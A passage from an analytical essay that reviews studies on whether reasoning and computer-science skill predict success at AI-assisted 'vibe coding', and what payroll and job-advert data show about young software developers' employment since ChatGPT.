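One study has come close to testing reasoning directly, though with students rather than working developers. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), presented at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, studied 100 students from two universities in Zurich. All had taken an introductory computer science course and used language models for programming. About half studied engineering or technology.

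Each student took three tests:

- **Computer science:** 12 questions on definitions, on tracing what a short program does and on completing unfinished programs. They used pseudocode, a notation that belongs to no particular programming language.
- **General reasoning:** 16 puzzles to solve in 12 minutes, using words, letter series, pattern grids and shapes to rotate in the mind.
- **Writing:** an essay explaining a technical concept to an educated reader outside the field.

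The students also built three small applications with buttons and menus by instructing an AI agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave them no written description, because they could have pasted it into the chat. The students tried out a working sample and had to describe it in their own words. One task was to copy the sample, another was to add a feature to it, and the third used a toy application whose labels gave no hint of a purpose. The screen hid the code and blurred it while the model was writing. A grader who didn't know whose work it was scored each feature, and the average score was 0.45 out of 1.

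### How well the tests predicted success

A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two scores rise and fall together. At 0, one score does not help predict the other, and at 1 it predicts the other exactly. The middle column of the table converts the correlations into chances, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If a test had no connection with performance, the chance would be 50%.

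| Test | Correlation with performance | Chance that a student in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the applications | Correlation with reasoning held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 | about 63% | 0.28 |
| General reasoning | 0.35 | about 61% | – |
| Writing | 0.29 | about 59% | 0.19 |

All three tests helped predict success, but none predicted it well. Computer science and writing scores together accounted for about 21% of the variation between students.

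Students who reason well also tend to do well in computer science, so the 0.39 correlation might have reflected reasoning alone. To check, Thorgeirsson and colleagues held reasoning constant. The direct way is to compare students with the same reasoning score and see whether those who know more computer science still build better applications. A sample of 100 has too few students at each score, so researchers instead subtract from the computer science and application scores what the reasoning scores predict, then correlate the remainders.

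Among students of equal reasoning ability, computer science still had a correlation of 0.28 with performance. The correlation for writing fell to 0.19, which is not statistically significant. If writing had no connection with performance among these students, chance would produce a correlation at least that large about one time in fifteen. The plausible range for writing runs from about −0.01 to 0.39, which includes 0.28, so the study doesn't establish that computer science matters more than writing.

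The reasoning test was also noisy, with a reliability of 0.625. This means roughly that if the same students took two equivalent versions, their scores would correlate at 0.625. Controlling for a noisy score only partly controls for the ability, so the 0.28 may still include some of the effect of reasoning. The standard correction for this noise lowers the figure to about 0.20. The computer science test was noisy too, with a reliability of 0.73, and correcting for both raises the figure to about 0.25.

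Both tests measure some formal reasoning, so it is unclear which of these numbers bears on the claim about it. The computer science test involves tracing programs, which requires working out what follows from stated rules, as well as recalling definitions, which does not. The general reasoning test includes some deduction, but also rotating shapes. Holding reasoning constant removes part of the skill the claim is about. The published correlations imply that reasoning keeps about 0.23 when computer science is held constant, so each test predicts something the other misses. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science courses may teach structured thinking, such as breaking a problem into parts, or may simply supply the vocabulary for describing software.

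The quality of students' prompts predicted success better than any of the tests. A grader who saw neither the essays nor the applications rated each student's prompts for coherence, clarity and suitable detail, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with performance. Practice with AI does not explain the results, because students who used language models more frequently tended to build worse applications (a correlation of −0.26) and scored no better or worse in computer science. They also wrote weaker essays, perhaps because weak writers turn to AI more.

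### What the students did not have to do

The sample application already showed what the program should do. In the discount example, this would be like letting students enter orders at a working till and work out the rule from the results. A banner listed the features they hadn't tried, and in all but 3 of the 300 submissions they had tried them all. The students had to describe precisely what they saw, without having to notice cases that nobody had thought of.

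The study also has no comparison without AI. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 282 undergraduates in which several cognitive skills correlated with scores on the same computer science test, so reasoning and programming ability were related without AI. If the Zurich students had written the applications by hand, their computer science scores might have predicted their results even better. In that case, AI would have narrowed the gap, and the 0.39 would reflect the part that remained.

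Every student had some training in computer science, so the study excludes the people who would be least likely to succeed if the claim is true. Correlations usually shrink when everyone in a sample is similar, so the link might be stronger in the general population. The applications were also visual, and many mistakes in them show on the screen. In one part of a task, students had to make the program add up the cost and protein in a meal plan and compare the totals with targets. Success on that part correlated at 0.32 with computer science and 0.20 with writing, slightly less than for the applications as a whole.

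Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) had agents build the same application 90 times from one detailed specification. The best models scored close to the maximum. Raising a model's reasoning setting from high to extra high increased the share of runs that were perfect on the first try from 28% to 89%, and cut the number of corrective prompts to about a fifth. With such a model, the Zurich students would have spent less time correcting mistakes, so any part of the 0.39 that came from skill at correcting should shrink. But Mehta's agents were given the specification, and producing one was the students' main job.

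### When the task comes fully specified

Background skill matters less when someone else has written the specification. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses from a full set of written rules. The students were randomly assigned either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so that they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone had first taken a 12-question quiz on the languages used to build web pages.

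Among students who used the chatbot, those with higher quiz scores built more accurate games. Among students who used the agent, quiz scores made no detectable difference because nearly everyone did well. In both groups, students with higher quiz scores were better at answering questions about their own code.

The quiz tested knowledge of web languages, not reasoning. With about 27 students in each group, even a correlation of 0.35 would not have been statistically significant. Still, the contrast with Zurich is what one would expect if formal skill stays useful for specifying what a program should do but stops being useful for writing the code.

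*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), a larger study, found something similar outside programming. (This is Ben Weidmann; Theo Weidmann worked on the Zurich study.) It analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. People answered about 56% of the questions correctly on their own. After adjusting for question difficulty, GPT-4o raised their accuracy by 24 percentage points, and a much weaker model raised it by 16.

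The least able people gained most, partly because the most able had less room to improve. AI roughly halved the advantage of being good at such questions. The researchers estimate that if one person has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, someone one step higher on the ability scale has a 73% chance when both work alone. If both have AI and the first person's chance is again 50%, they estimate the second person's is only 61%.

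This is the clearest evidence that AI narrows gaps in reasoning ability itself, since many of the questions required reasoning and the same people answered with and without AI. But multiple-choice questions are fully specified, because someone has already decided what to ask and made sure that one of the options is right.

### Anthropic's expertise rating

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions covers about 235,000 people, far more than these experiments, but nobody in it took a test. Instead, Claude read each transcript and rated how expert the person seemed at that task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. Claude also judged whether each session succeeded, and "verified" success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

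| How sessions ended | Rated novice | Rated intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failure with no code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions of the same kind of work, on the same subject, in the same month, at a similar estimated value, and by people in the same broad group of occupations. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the problem brought most of the benefit.

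A background in software mattered much less. People in software occupations reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. The gap stayed at five percentage points over the seven months of the study, although both groups improved. Anthropic concludes that the ability to steer Claude comes more from knowing the domain well than from being able to write code.

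The problem is that Claude's ratings of domain expertise in the study partly measure specification and checking, the two skills that will keep their value according to the claim about formal reasoning. Claude looks at "how precisely the user frames their directions", which is specification, and at what they ask to have verified, which is part of checking. It also looks at whether the user or Claude more often corrects the other.

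Anthropic's example of an expert shows how hard it is to separate domain expertise from reasoning ability. An accountant who has never used Python tells Claude exactly which rules a program must enforce for reconciling accounts, then catches an unusual month-end case that it gets wrong. Knowing the rules is domain expertise, but the accountant also stated them exactly and found a case they didn't cover. An accountant who knew the same rules but described them vaguely would get a lower rating.

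Claude's expertise ratings can't show whether users succeed because they know the problem well or because they state it precisely. Suppose that half of all users know the problem well, half state it precisely, and the two traits are unrelated. A quarter of users then have both traits, half have one, and a quarter have neither. Suppose Claude rates these groups as experts, intermediates and novices, respectively. If only precision matters, and precise users succeed 35% of the time and vague ones 15%, then experts succeed 35% of the time, intermediates 25% and novices 15%. The three groups get the same results if only knowledge matters and the success rates are again 35% and 15%. Anthropic would have to rate precision and knowledge separately to tell the difference.

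Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcript, which also risks circularity. A user may have to correct Claude for reasons unrelated to expertise, and those reasons may also make the session fail. The verified success rate also depends on how people work, since someone who never saves changes in a version-control system or runs tests leaves less evidence of success. Managers had the highest verified success rate of any large occupation, but Anthropic notes that they may be more likely to say when they have got what they wanted.

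The comparison by occupation doesn't rely on the expertise rating, and it suggests that training as a programmer adds little to success. But Claude inferred the occupations too, and people outside software who choose to use a coding agent are probably more technical than their colleagues.

### Abilities other than reasoning

Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at answering the questions alone. They estimated the correlation between the two at 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone, which let the researchers measure their ability better. They propose that the difference comes from theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and intends. In the shop example, a person with good theory of mind would realise that the model has no information about whether customers pay for membership, and would supply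 it.

To measure theory of mind, Riedl and Weidmann had language models score each person's prompts for signs of it. The scores predicted how well people did with AI but did not reliably predict how well they did alone. The evidence is thin because the estimated difference of 0.65 had a plausible range of 0.02 to 1.26, which comes close to zero. The scores also come from the prompts, which raises the same problem as Anthropic's rating. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a well-specified prompt might get a better answer whether or not its writer thought about what the model knew. When they controlled for the prompts' length, concreteness, readability and spelling, the link between the scores and the quality of the AI's answers grew stronger, but none of those measures shows whether a prompt covered every case.

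Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, ran a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. Access to the model improved results on average. Skill at drawing out, filtering and verifying the model's answers predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or did worse with AI. The finding is evidence against the simple view that general ability determines who benefits, but not against the claim about formal reasoning, because verifying an answer is a form of checking.

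Knowing the limits of one's own judgment may matter too. In an earlier experiment on classifying images, less able participants gained more from AI, and among people of equal ability, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) examined the same traits in 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. It also found that those who were less accurate alone improved more with AI, after controlling for how well their confidence matched their accuracy. A radiologist who can tell when their own judgment is unreliable knows when to defer to the AI, and a developer might use the same ability to decide which parts of the AI's code to read closely.

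### Careful reading by working developers

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), Latif, Raihan and colleagues surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly professional developers, and watched 14 developers build an application with their own AI tools. Only 25% of respondents said they read every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it, and almost all had accepted code that turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully had done this less often (a correlation of −0.53). People who planned their prompts or split large tasks into steps were also less inclined to accept an answer because it sounded confident.

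Halfway through each observed session, the researchers asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. Developers who had written the relevant code, or had deliberately read it, went straight to the right file, while some of the others could not find it at all. Seniority didn't predict who could find it. Two developers had typed almost none of their code but were just as fast, because their team's shared instructions had made the agent use a structure they already knew.

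Interviewees most often said that understanding fundamentals separates good AI-assisted developers from poor ones. One developer thought that juniors take up AI faster but don't understand the edge cases, where AI is "very bad". But another, with fourteen years' experience, admitted knowing little about working with AI.

These opinions come from people who have an interest in believing that their own fundamentals matter. The 14 also came from the researchers' professional network, and the survey answers are self-reports. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that a conscientious person might report both careful reading and few bugs without being any better at reasoning. People's judgments of their own results are a weak substitute for tests. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 vibe coders, people who couldn't code described the quality of AI-written code in much the same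 terms as professional developers did.

### An experiment that would settle it

Few studies directly compare novices and experts. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, drew on 144 sources that described who vibe coding is for or what it is used for. It reports no finding on how novices and experts differ because it recorded only which audience each source addressed.

The closest thing to a decisive experiment took place in August 2026 at a large IT services firm in India, but its results are not yet public. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), the preregistered plan, lists 6,806 eligible employees, of whom the researchers expected about 5,000 to attend. The employees first took tests of coding knowledge, working memory and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, measured with pattern puzzles).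 The researchers then randomly assigned them to work for a day with no AI, with a weaker model, or with a choice of models that included stronger ones, and scored their programs with hidden tests.

Each person did half of the tasks from a formal assignment that listed every rule. For the other half, they worked from the transcript of an interview in which a colleague without technical training described what was needed. The researchers predict that the benefit of AI will depend more on fluid intelligence and memory than on coding knowledge and experience. If they are right, this will support the idea that AI raises the value of thinking ability relative to what people already know.

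The firm also avoided a problem that METR had been unable to solve, which was that volunteers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI. It removed every participant's existing AI tools without warning, so people could not decline tasks to keep them.

Parts of the study's design make its results harder to apply to the claim. The interviews contain everything needed to pass the tests, so participants have to find the rules in a conversation but never have to notice that one is missing. The researchers also dropped any task that the best model solved on its first attempt when given the formal assignment, so the remaining tasks are ones where people are more likely to make a difference. Employees who can't code all get AI, and the analysis assumes they would have scored zero without it. That assumption makes it easy to find that AI narrows the gap between them and the developers.

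A trial that settled the question would need to test formal reasoning separately from general intelligence, perhaps with the "if p then q" problems that Attridge and Inglis used. Some short tests may be too easy. *How Does Cognitive Capability and Personality Influence Problem Solving in Coding Interview Puzzles?* (2025) gave 40 practitioners and 40 students a timed test of grammatical reasoning, and both groups did well, so the scores separated people poorly.

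The researchers would also have to leave gaps in the instructions. Participants could question someone playing a shopkeeper from a script, who would answer their questions but volunteer nothing. The hidden tests would include cases like the member with a £50 order, so anyone who never asked about small orders would probably fail some of them. *From Prompts to Propositions* (2025) used a language model to extract the conditions stated in more than 1,500 student prompts, and found that struggling students changed their prompts more. The same method could show how many of the necessary conditions each participant had specified before the agent began.

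To test whether reasoning ability matters more when people use AI, a study could give each participant one task in their own field and one in an unfamiliar field, with AI use assigned at random. If reasoning scores predicted results more strongly with AI than without it in both fields, that would be initial support for the claim. If they predicted results less strongly with AI, AI would be narrowing the gap. If people did well only in their own field, whatever their reasoning scores, domain expertise would be the better explanation. The researchers would have to report the size of the differences as well as the correlations, because AI can bring people's results closer together while making their ranking easier to predict from reasoning scores.

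If reasoning correlated with results at 0.20 without AI and 0.35 with it, the trial would need about 600 people in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 1,200 people in total, twelve times as many as took part in Zurich. Researchers would also have to repeat the trial as models improved, since a model that automatically prompted users about small orders would remove the advantage of people who think to ask about them.

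A one-day trial can show who does better work with AI, but not who is still employed five years later or what they earn. Learning that would require following the same people over time. The employees Bennett and colleagues tested would be a good group to start with, because their scores are already on record and they all began at the same firm.

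## What employment and pay data show for software workers

Until researchers follow people whose reasoning they have tested, the best evidence on who keeps a job comes from payroll records, official surveys and job adverts. Payroll records include a worker's age, occupation and pay, and adverts list the experience an employer wants, but neither shows how well anyone reasons. These sources can therefore show whether employment and pay are diverging among software workers, but not directly whether differences in reasoning are the cause.

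### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed payroll evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that used ADP throughout. It divides occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to automation by language models. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, while cleaners and forklift drivers are in the least exposed.

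Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 at these firms fell 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose 10% in the three less exposed groups. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025.

Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, whereas a slump in an industry would normally hurt its older staff too. There is also no sign of mass job losses, since total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

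The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and their departure rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. Firms adjusted pay much less than hiring, and base pay changed by similar amounts across age groups and levels of exposure. But the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid, exposed jobs such as software development.

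The decline also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude, and whether they hand those tasks over or work on them with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. For an occupation one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on this measure, the change in young people's employment was about 10 percentage points worse. The link weakened with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Where users mostly work on tasks with Claude, young people's employment showed no such fall, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This is what one would expect if AI substitutes for workers in some jobs and complements them in others.

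### The number of developers

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the three economists work, updates their figures every month. In its July 2026 release, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen sharply since ChatGPT's launch, while the next-youngest groups had shrunk modestly and the number of older developers had grown. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the number of the youngest developers had fallen nearly 20% from 2024, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026).

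In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) used a monthly government survey to study coders of all ages, counting people in occupations where programming is an important skill. To separate trouble in coding from trouble in the industries that employ coders, they estimated how many coders there would be if coders had stayed a fixed share of each industry's workforce. If an industry with 1,000 employees, 100 of them coders, shrinks to 900 employees, they would expect 90 coders to remain. If only 80 do, they attribute the other 10 losses to something specific to coding. After this adjustment, coder employment has grown about 3% a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before, though it has still grown.

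Total developer employment can grow even when employment among young developers falls steeply, because there are few of them. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of jobs in the Stanford lab's sample in November 2022. If their share of developer jobs was similar, a 20% fall in their employment would remove about 1.5% of developer jobs, and 2% growth among older developers would more than make up for it.

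Whether total employment keeps growing depends on how much more software customers buy as it gets cheaper. TPRI (2026), a technology policy group at Boston University, argues that earlier gains in software productivity created more jobs for developers through lower prices and new products. Crane and Soto think such growth is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop products. But more demand for software may not mean more demand for beginners. In the payroll data, the number of experienced developers grew while the number of beginners fell.

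### Studies that find little change

Studies of all workers together tend to find small effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys on AI chatbot use in Denmark to official employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced the tools, and workers reported being more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers could rule out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2%. Firms had mainly reorganised tasks, adding work such as overseeing AI. Some AI users moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to change the average.

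In the United States, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release (*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*). Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs.

Most of these results are compatible with the payroll study, which also found no general fall in employment. Only the Danish evidence directly contradicts it. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who reviewed an earlier version of the Danish study, note that demand for novices fell in the United States but not in Denmark. One possible reason is that the Danish result covers the first two years of chatbots, while the American gap grew further in 2025 and 2026 as coding agents spread. Danish firms may also have hired differently for reasons unrelated to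 AI.

A more serious worry is that ADP's customers may not represent the American economy. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the ADP sample, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large official survey, the gap was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

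The two sources agree much better for software. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the official survey. This sector includes contractors that design software and computer systems for other firms, and Crane and Soto find that these contractors employ about 40% of coders. Most of the disagreement between the sources comes from education, health care and public administration.

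Comparisons within firms are less settled. They control for anything that affects a whole firm equally, such as the loss of a big customer. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this method to estimate a relative fall of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed group, which includes developers. With newer data and better occupation codes, the same method gives about 5%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The estimate for the second most exposed group held up, at about 12%.

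*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) uses American résumés and job adverts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that this study also found fewer people entering junior roles. Some researchers compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but adopters may differ in other ways. A firm that has already decided to manage with fewer juniors has a good reason to buy AI tools, and the comparison would then wrongly attribute the fall in junior jobs to the tools.

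### Interest rates, over-hiring and graduates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and make no causal claim. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, they add that no single study is definitive. They tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table shows how far the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the sample since 2018. A negative number in the last column means that the exposed occupations could have come out ahead.

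| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in percentage points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Rising interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage firms from hiring people for projects that pay off years later, including much software. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, describes two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after the rate rises but before ChatGPT. It adds that AI models could do very little in 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that factors other than AI probably explain the earliest declines.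 With the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024.

The second row of the table suggests that interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but the measure behind it is a poor guide to software. It is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, and those responses were strongest in goods-producing industries. The gap kept widening for years after rates peaked, which is a better reason to doubt that rates explain it.

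Pandemic over-hiring explains more of the decline, but not all of it. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to other occupations between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise. The remaining 17 points came afterwards. If firms had simply been correcting for over-hiring, the decline should have stopped in late 2022.

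The pattern extends beyond the technology industry, where over-hiring was most notorious. At firms in the sample since 2021, the estimated gap is 19 points with or without computer occupations, and about 17 without technology firms. So the pattern can't be explained by over-hiring in technology, or by a 2022 tax change that stopped American firms from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. But this evidence concerns other occupations, so over-hiring and the tax change could still account for much of the fall among developers, on top of whatever AI did. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* notes that the boom left technology companies well staffed, which would partly explain why they have fewer vacancies.

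Any slowdown in hiring also shows up first among the youngest workers. Suppose a firm employs 100 developers aged 22 to 25, spread evenly across the four ages. Each year 25 of them turn 26 and leave the group, even if nobody leaves the firm. If the firm normally hires 25 people in that age group and cuts this to 15, the group shrinks by 10% in a year. Older groups also gain workers who age into them, as does the 22-to-25 group in occupations that people enter at 18. A general hiring slowdown could therefore open a gap in young workers' employment between graduate jobs, which tend to be more exposed to AI, and other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recognise this problem, but respond that a similar gap appears in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

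The share of workers with degrees is the hardest factor to separate from the effect of AI. Holding it constant halves the gap, and what remains could plausibly be zero. Graduates' prospects may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. Or AI may substitute best for the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, in which case holding degrees constant removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to tell apart with this data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI.

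One piece of evidence does point towards AI. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least where they use it least. However, the high-use states may also be where technology firms cluster and over-hiring was worst.

The growing number of computing graduates is a weak explanation for the fall in employment. More graduates competing for the same jobs should lower pay, and lower pay should lead firms to hire more people. But firms employ fewer young developers, and for a while after ChatGPT's release, young developers' base pay rose slightly faster than older developers' pay. Larger graduating classes could still explain why many graduates feel the fall so sharply. If 100 computing graduates compete for 90 jobs, 10% go without. If 120 graduates compete for those 90 jobs, 25% go without. If the number of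 jobs also drops to 80, 33% go without. Most of the rise in this example comes from the extra graduates. The unemployment rate for computing graduates therefore can't show how much work AI has taken without the number of graduates.

### Vacancies and advertised pay

Job adverts for developers have partly recovered. *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, an index published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, stood at 72 on 1 May 2026, 28% below its February 2020 level. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, finds that developer adverts have grown by almost 15% since Claude Code appeared in late February 2025, while adverts of all kinds fell by 7%. Occupations more exposed to AI generally lost the most adverts between 2022 and 2026, but they have also generally rebounded the most in the past year.

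Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in developer adverts between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the increase, and many of these were presumably senior too. According to Fortune (2026), more than 47% of developer adverts on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026.

The Burning Glass Institute, a job-market research group, and the charity Girls Who Code examined tens of millions of job adverts. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports their figures for software developers.

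| Adverts for software developers | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share asking for two years' experience or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
| Share asking for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Median advertised pay, entry level | about $95,000 | about $114,000 |
| Median advertised pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 |

Advertised pay rose by 26% for senior roles and 20% for entry-level roles, so senior pay went from 1.44 to 1.52 times entry-level pay. Inflation doesn't affect this ratio. Entry-level pay peaked at around $118,000 in late 2025 and has slipped since. Autor and Thompson forecast that AI would raise senior engineers' pay and lower entry-level pay. Their forecast was right about senior pay, but the entry-level part was wrong for nearly four years and may only now be starting to come true.

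Average advertised pay can also rise without any job paying more. Suppose firms advertise five junior jobs at $80,000 and five at $120,000, an average of $100,000. If they stop advertising four of the lower-paid jobs, the average rises to about $113,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may explain why young developers' pay rose faster than older developers' for a while, since firms may have cut back mainly on lower-paid hires.

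The payroll records still give some evidence of the rise in senior pay. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI. Among new hires, starting pay rose modestly faster in exposed jobs for older people, but showed no clear relationship with exposure for young ones. Firms may therefore be paying more to attract experienced people while giving existing staff smaller rises. These pay differences are small compared with the gap in employment.

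Job adverts are an imperfect guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling. A firm may also ask for ten years' experience because AI has taken over the simple work, or because so many developers are looking for a job that it can be choosy. Sources also disagree about the recent trend. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) concluded in November 2026, from data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, that demand for engineers had stalled. Indeed's figures cover American employers of every kind and mostly end in the spring, so both sources could be right.

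### Whether employers are paying more for reasoning

The shift from junior to senior developers doesn't show whether reasoning ability affects employment. Suppose firms used to employ 100 young developers, half of whom reason precisely, and now employ 80. They may have kept all 50 precise reasoners and 30 of the others, or 40 of each. A payroll study would find the same 20% fall either way, even though the others lost 40% of their jobs in the first case and both groups lost 20% in the second.

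Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest to addressing the gap in formal reasoning. They had a language model rate more than 7,500 job titles on how much each relies on codified knowledge, learned from courses and books, and tacit knowledge, learned through practice. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

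The model's instructions classed mathematics, programming, systems analysis and quality testing as codified. If formal reasoning is what people learn in such subjects, it belongs to the category in which young workers fared worse, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But the instructions classed making judgments and solving ill-defined problems as tacit, and specifying software involves both. In the discount rule example, working out the eight cases is close to mathematics, while noticing that the shopkeeper never mentioned small orders is closer to judgment.

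The evidence on codified knowledge is also weak. The ratings describe what a job requires, not how well its workers reason, and the link disappears after controlling for the share of workers with degrees. The link between tacit knowledge and senior employment remains after the same adjustment. The findings therefore support the value of experience more strongly than they count against the value of logic.

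Education is another rough proxy for reasoning ability. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report in their review that among junior staff at American companies that adopted AI, graduates of mid-tier universities lost the most. If university rank tracks reasoning and AI rewards precise reasoners, graduates of the lowest-ranked universities should have lost the most. Firms may have kept top graduates for their ability and lower-ranked ones for their lower salaries, in which case ability wasn't the only thing that protected jobs.

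The same review describes a shift in Chinese job adverts towards creativity and problem-solving, and away from skills that AI replaces easily, such as documentation and design. This is the most direct evidence here that employers want the kind of ability the claim is about. But that shift covers much more than formal reasoning, and it doesn't show that employers pay more for problem-solving skills.

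Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the Burning Glass study, comes close to endorsing the claim. Rao told Lichtenberg that more people will need the "rigorous quantitative skill set" of a computer science education, and that AI helps computationally minded people tackle hard problems while others use it to skip the thinking. The study's figures measure years of experience and pay, so they don't test this opinion. Girls Who Code's *Research* says the study found that basic computer science skills are becoming more relevant in a range of industries. The charity teaches programming, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

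Rachitsky's finding that product managers are doing best may be evidence that the job market favours domain expertise over formal reasoning. Product managers decide what a product should do, so they write specifications of a kind, usually in ordinary language. They need to know what customers want and get colleagues to agree on it, and few employers hire them for their skill in logic. If firms are short of people who can specify software, some seem to be filling the gap with people who know the customers. However, engineers still hold far more of the jobs in software.

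Hiring tests would be better evidence than adverts, because an employer can ask for "strong analytical skills" without being willing to pay more for them. Many software firms give applicants programming puzzles and have records of the pay they then offered. If firms value reasoning more than they did in 2021, the same difference in scores between equally experienced applicants should now lead to a larger difference in pay offers. Researchers would have to leave out tests taken at home, since applicants could have used an AI model to solve the puzzles.

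## Whether formal reasoning can be learned, and what AI use does to learning it

If employers paid more for formal reasoning, more people would have a reason to learn it, and the extra supply should eventually shrink the pay premium. The gap would last only if something prevented this. Some people may be unable to learn formal reasoning, as many programming teachers have believed, or people may stop learning it because AI now does the exercises that used to teach them.

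### Whether people come in two kinds

Teachers of programming often say that their students' marks form two humps, one for those who get it and one for those who don't. Two computer scientists at Middlesex University, Dehnadi and Bornat (2006), offered an explanation in *The camel has two humps*. They wrote that people had long suspected a natural aptitude for programming, but that no psychological test could detect it. Dehnadi, in *Saeed Dehnadi's Homepage (historical)*, then announced a test that "divides programming sheep from non-programming goats" before students have seen a program.

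The test had beginners predict what a few simple instructions would do. If a is 10 and b is 20, the instruction "a = b" copies b's value into a in most languages, so both become 20. A beginner wouldn't know that and might guess that the values swap. The test measured whether a student applied the same rule to every question, even if the rule was wrong. Following a rule consistently without knowing what it is for is close to formal reasoning, so if the test had worked, it would have been good evidence for a sharp divide.

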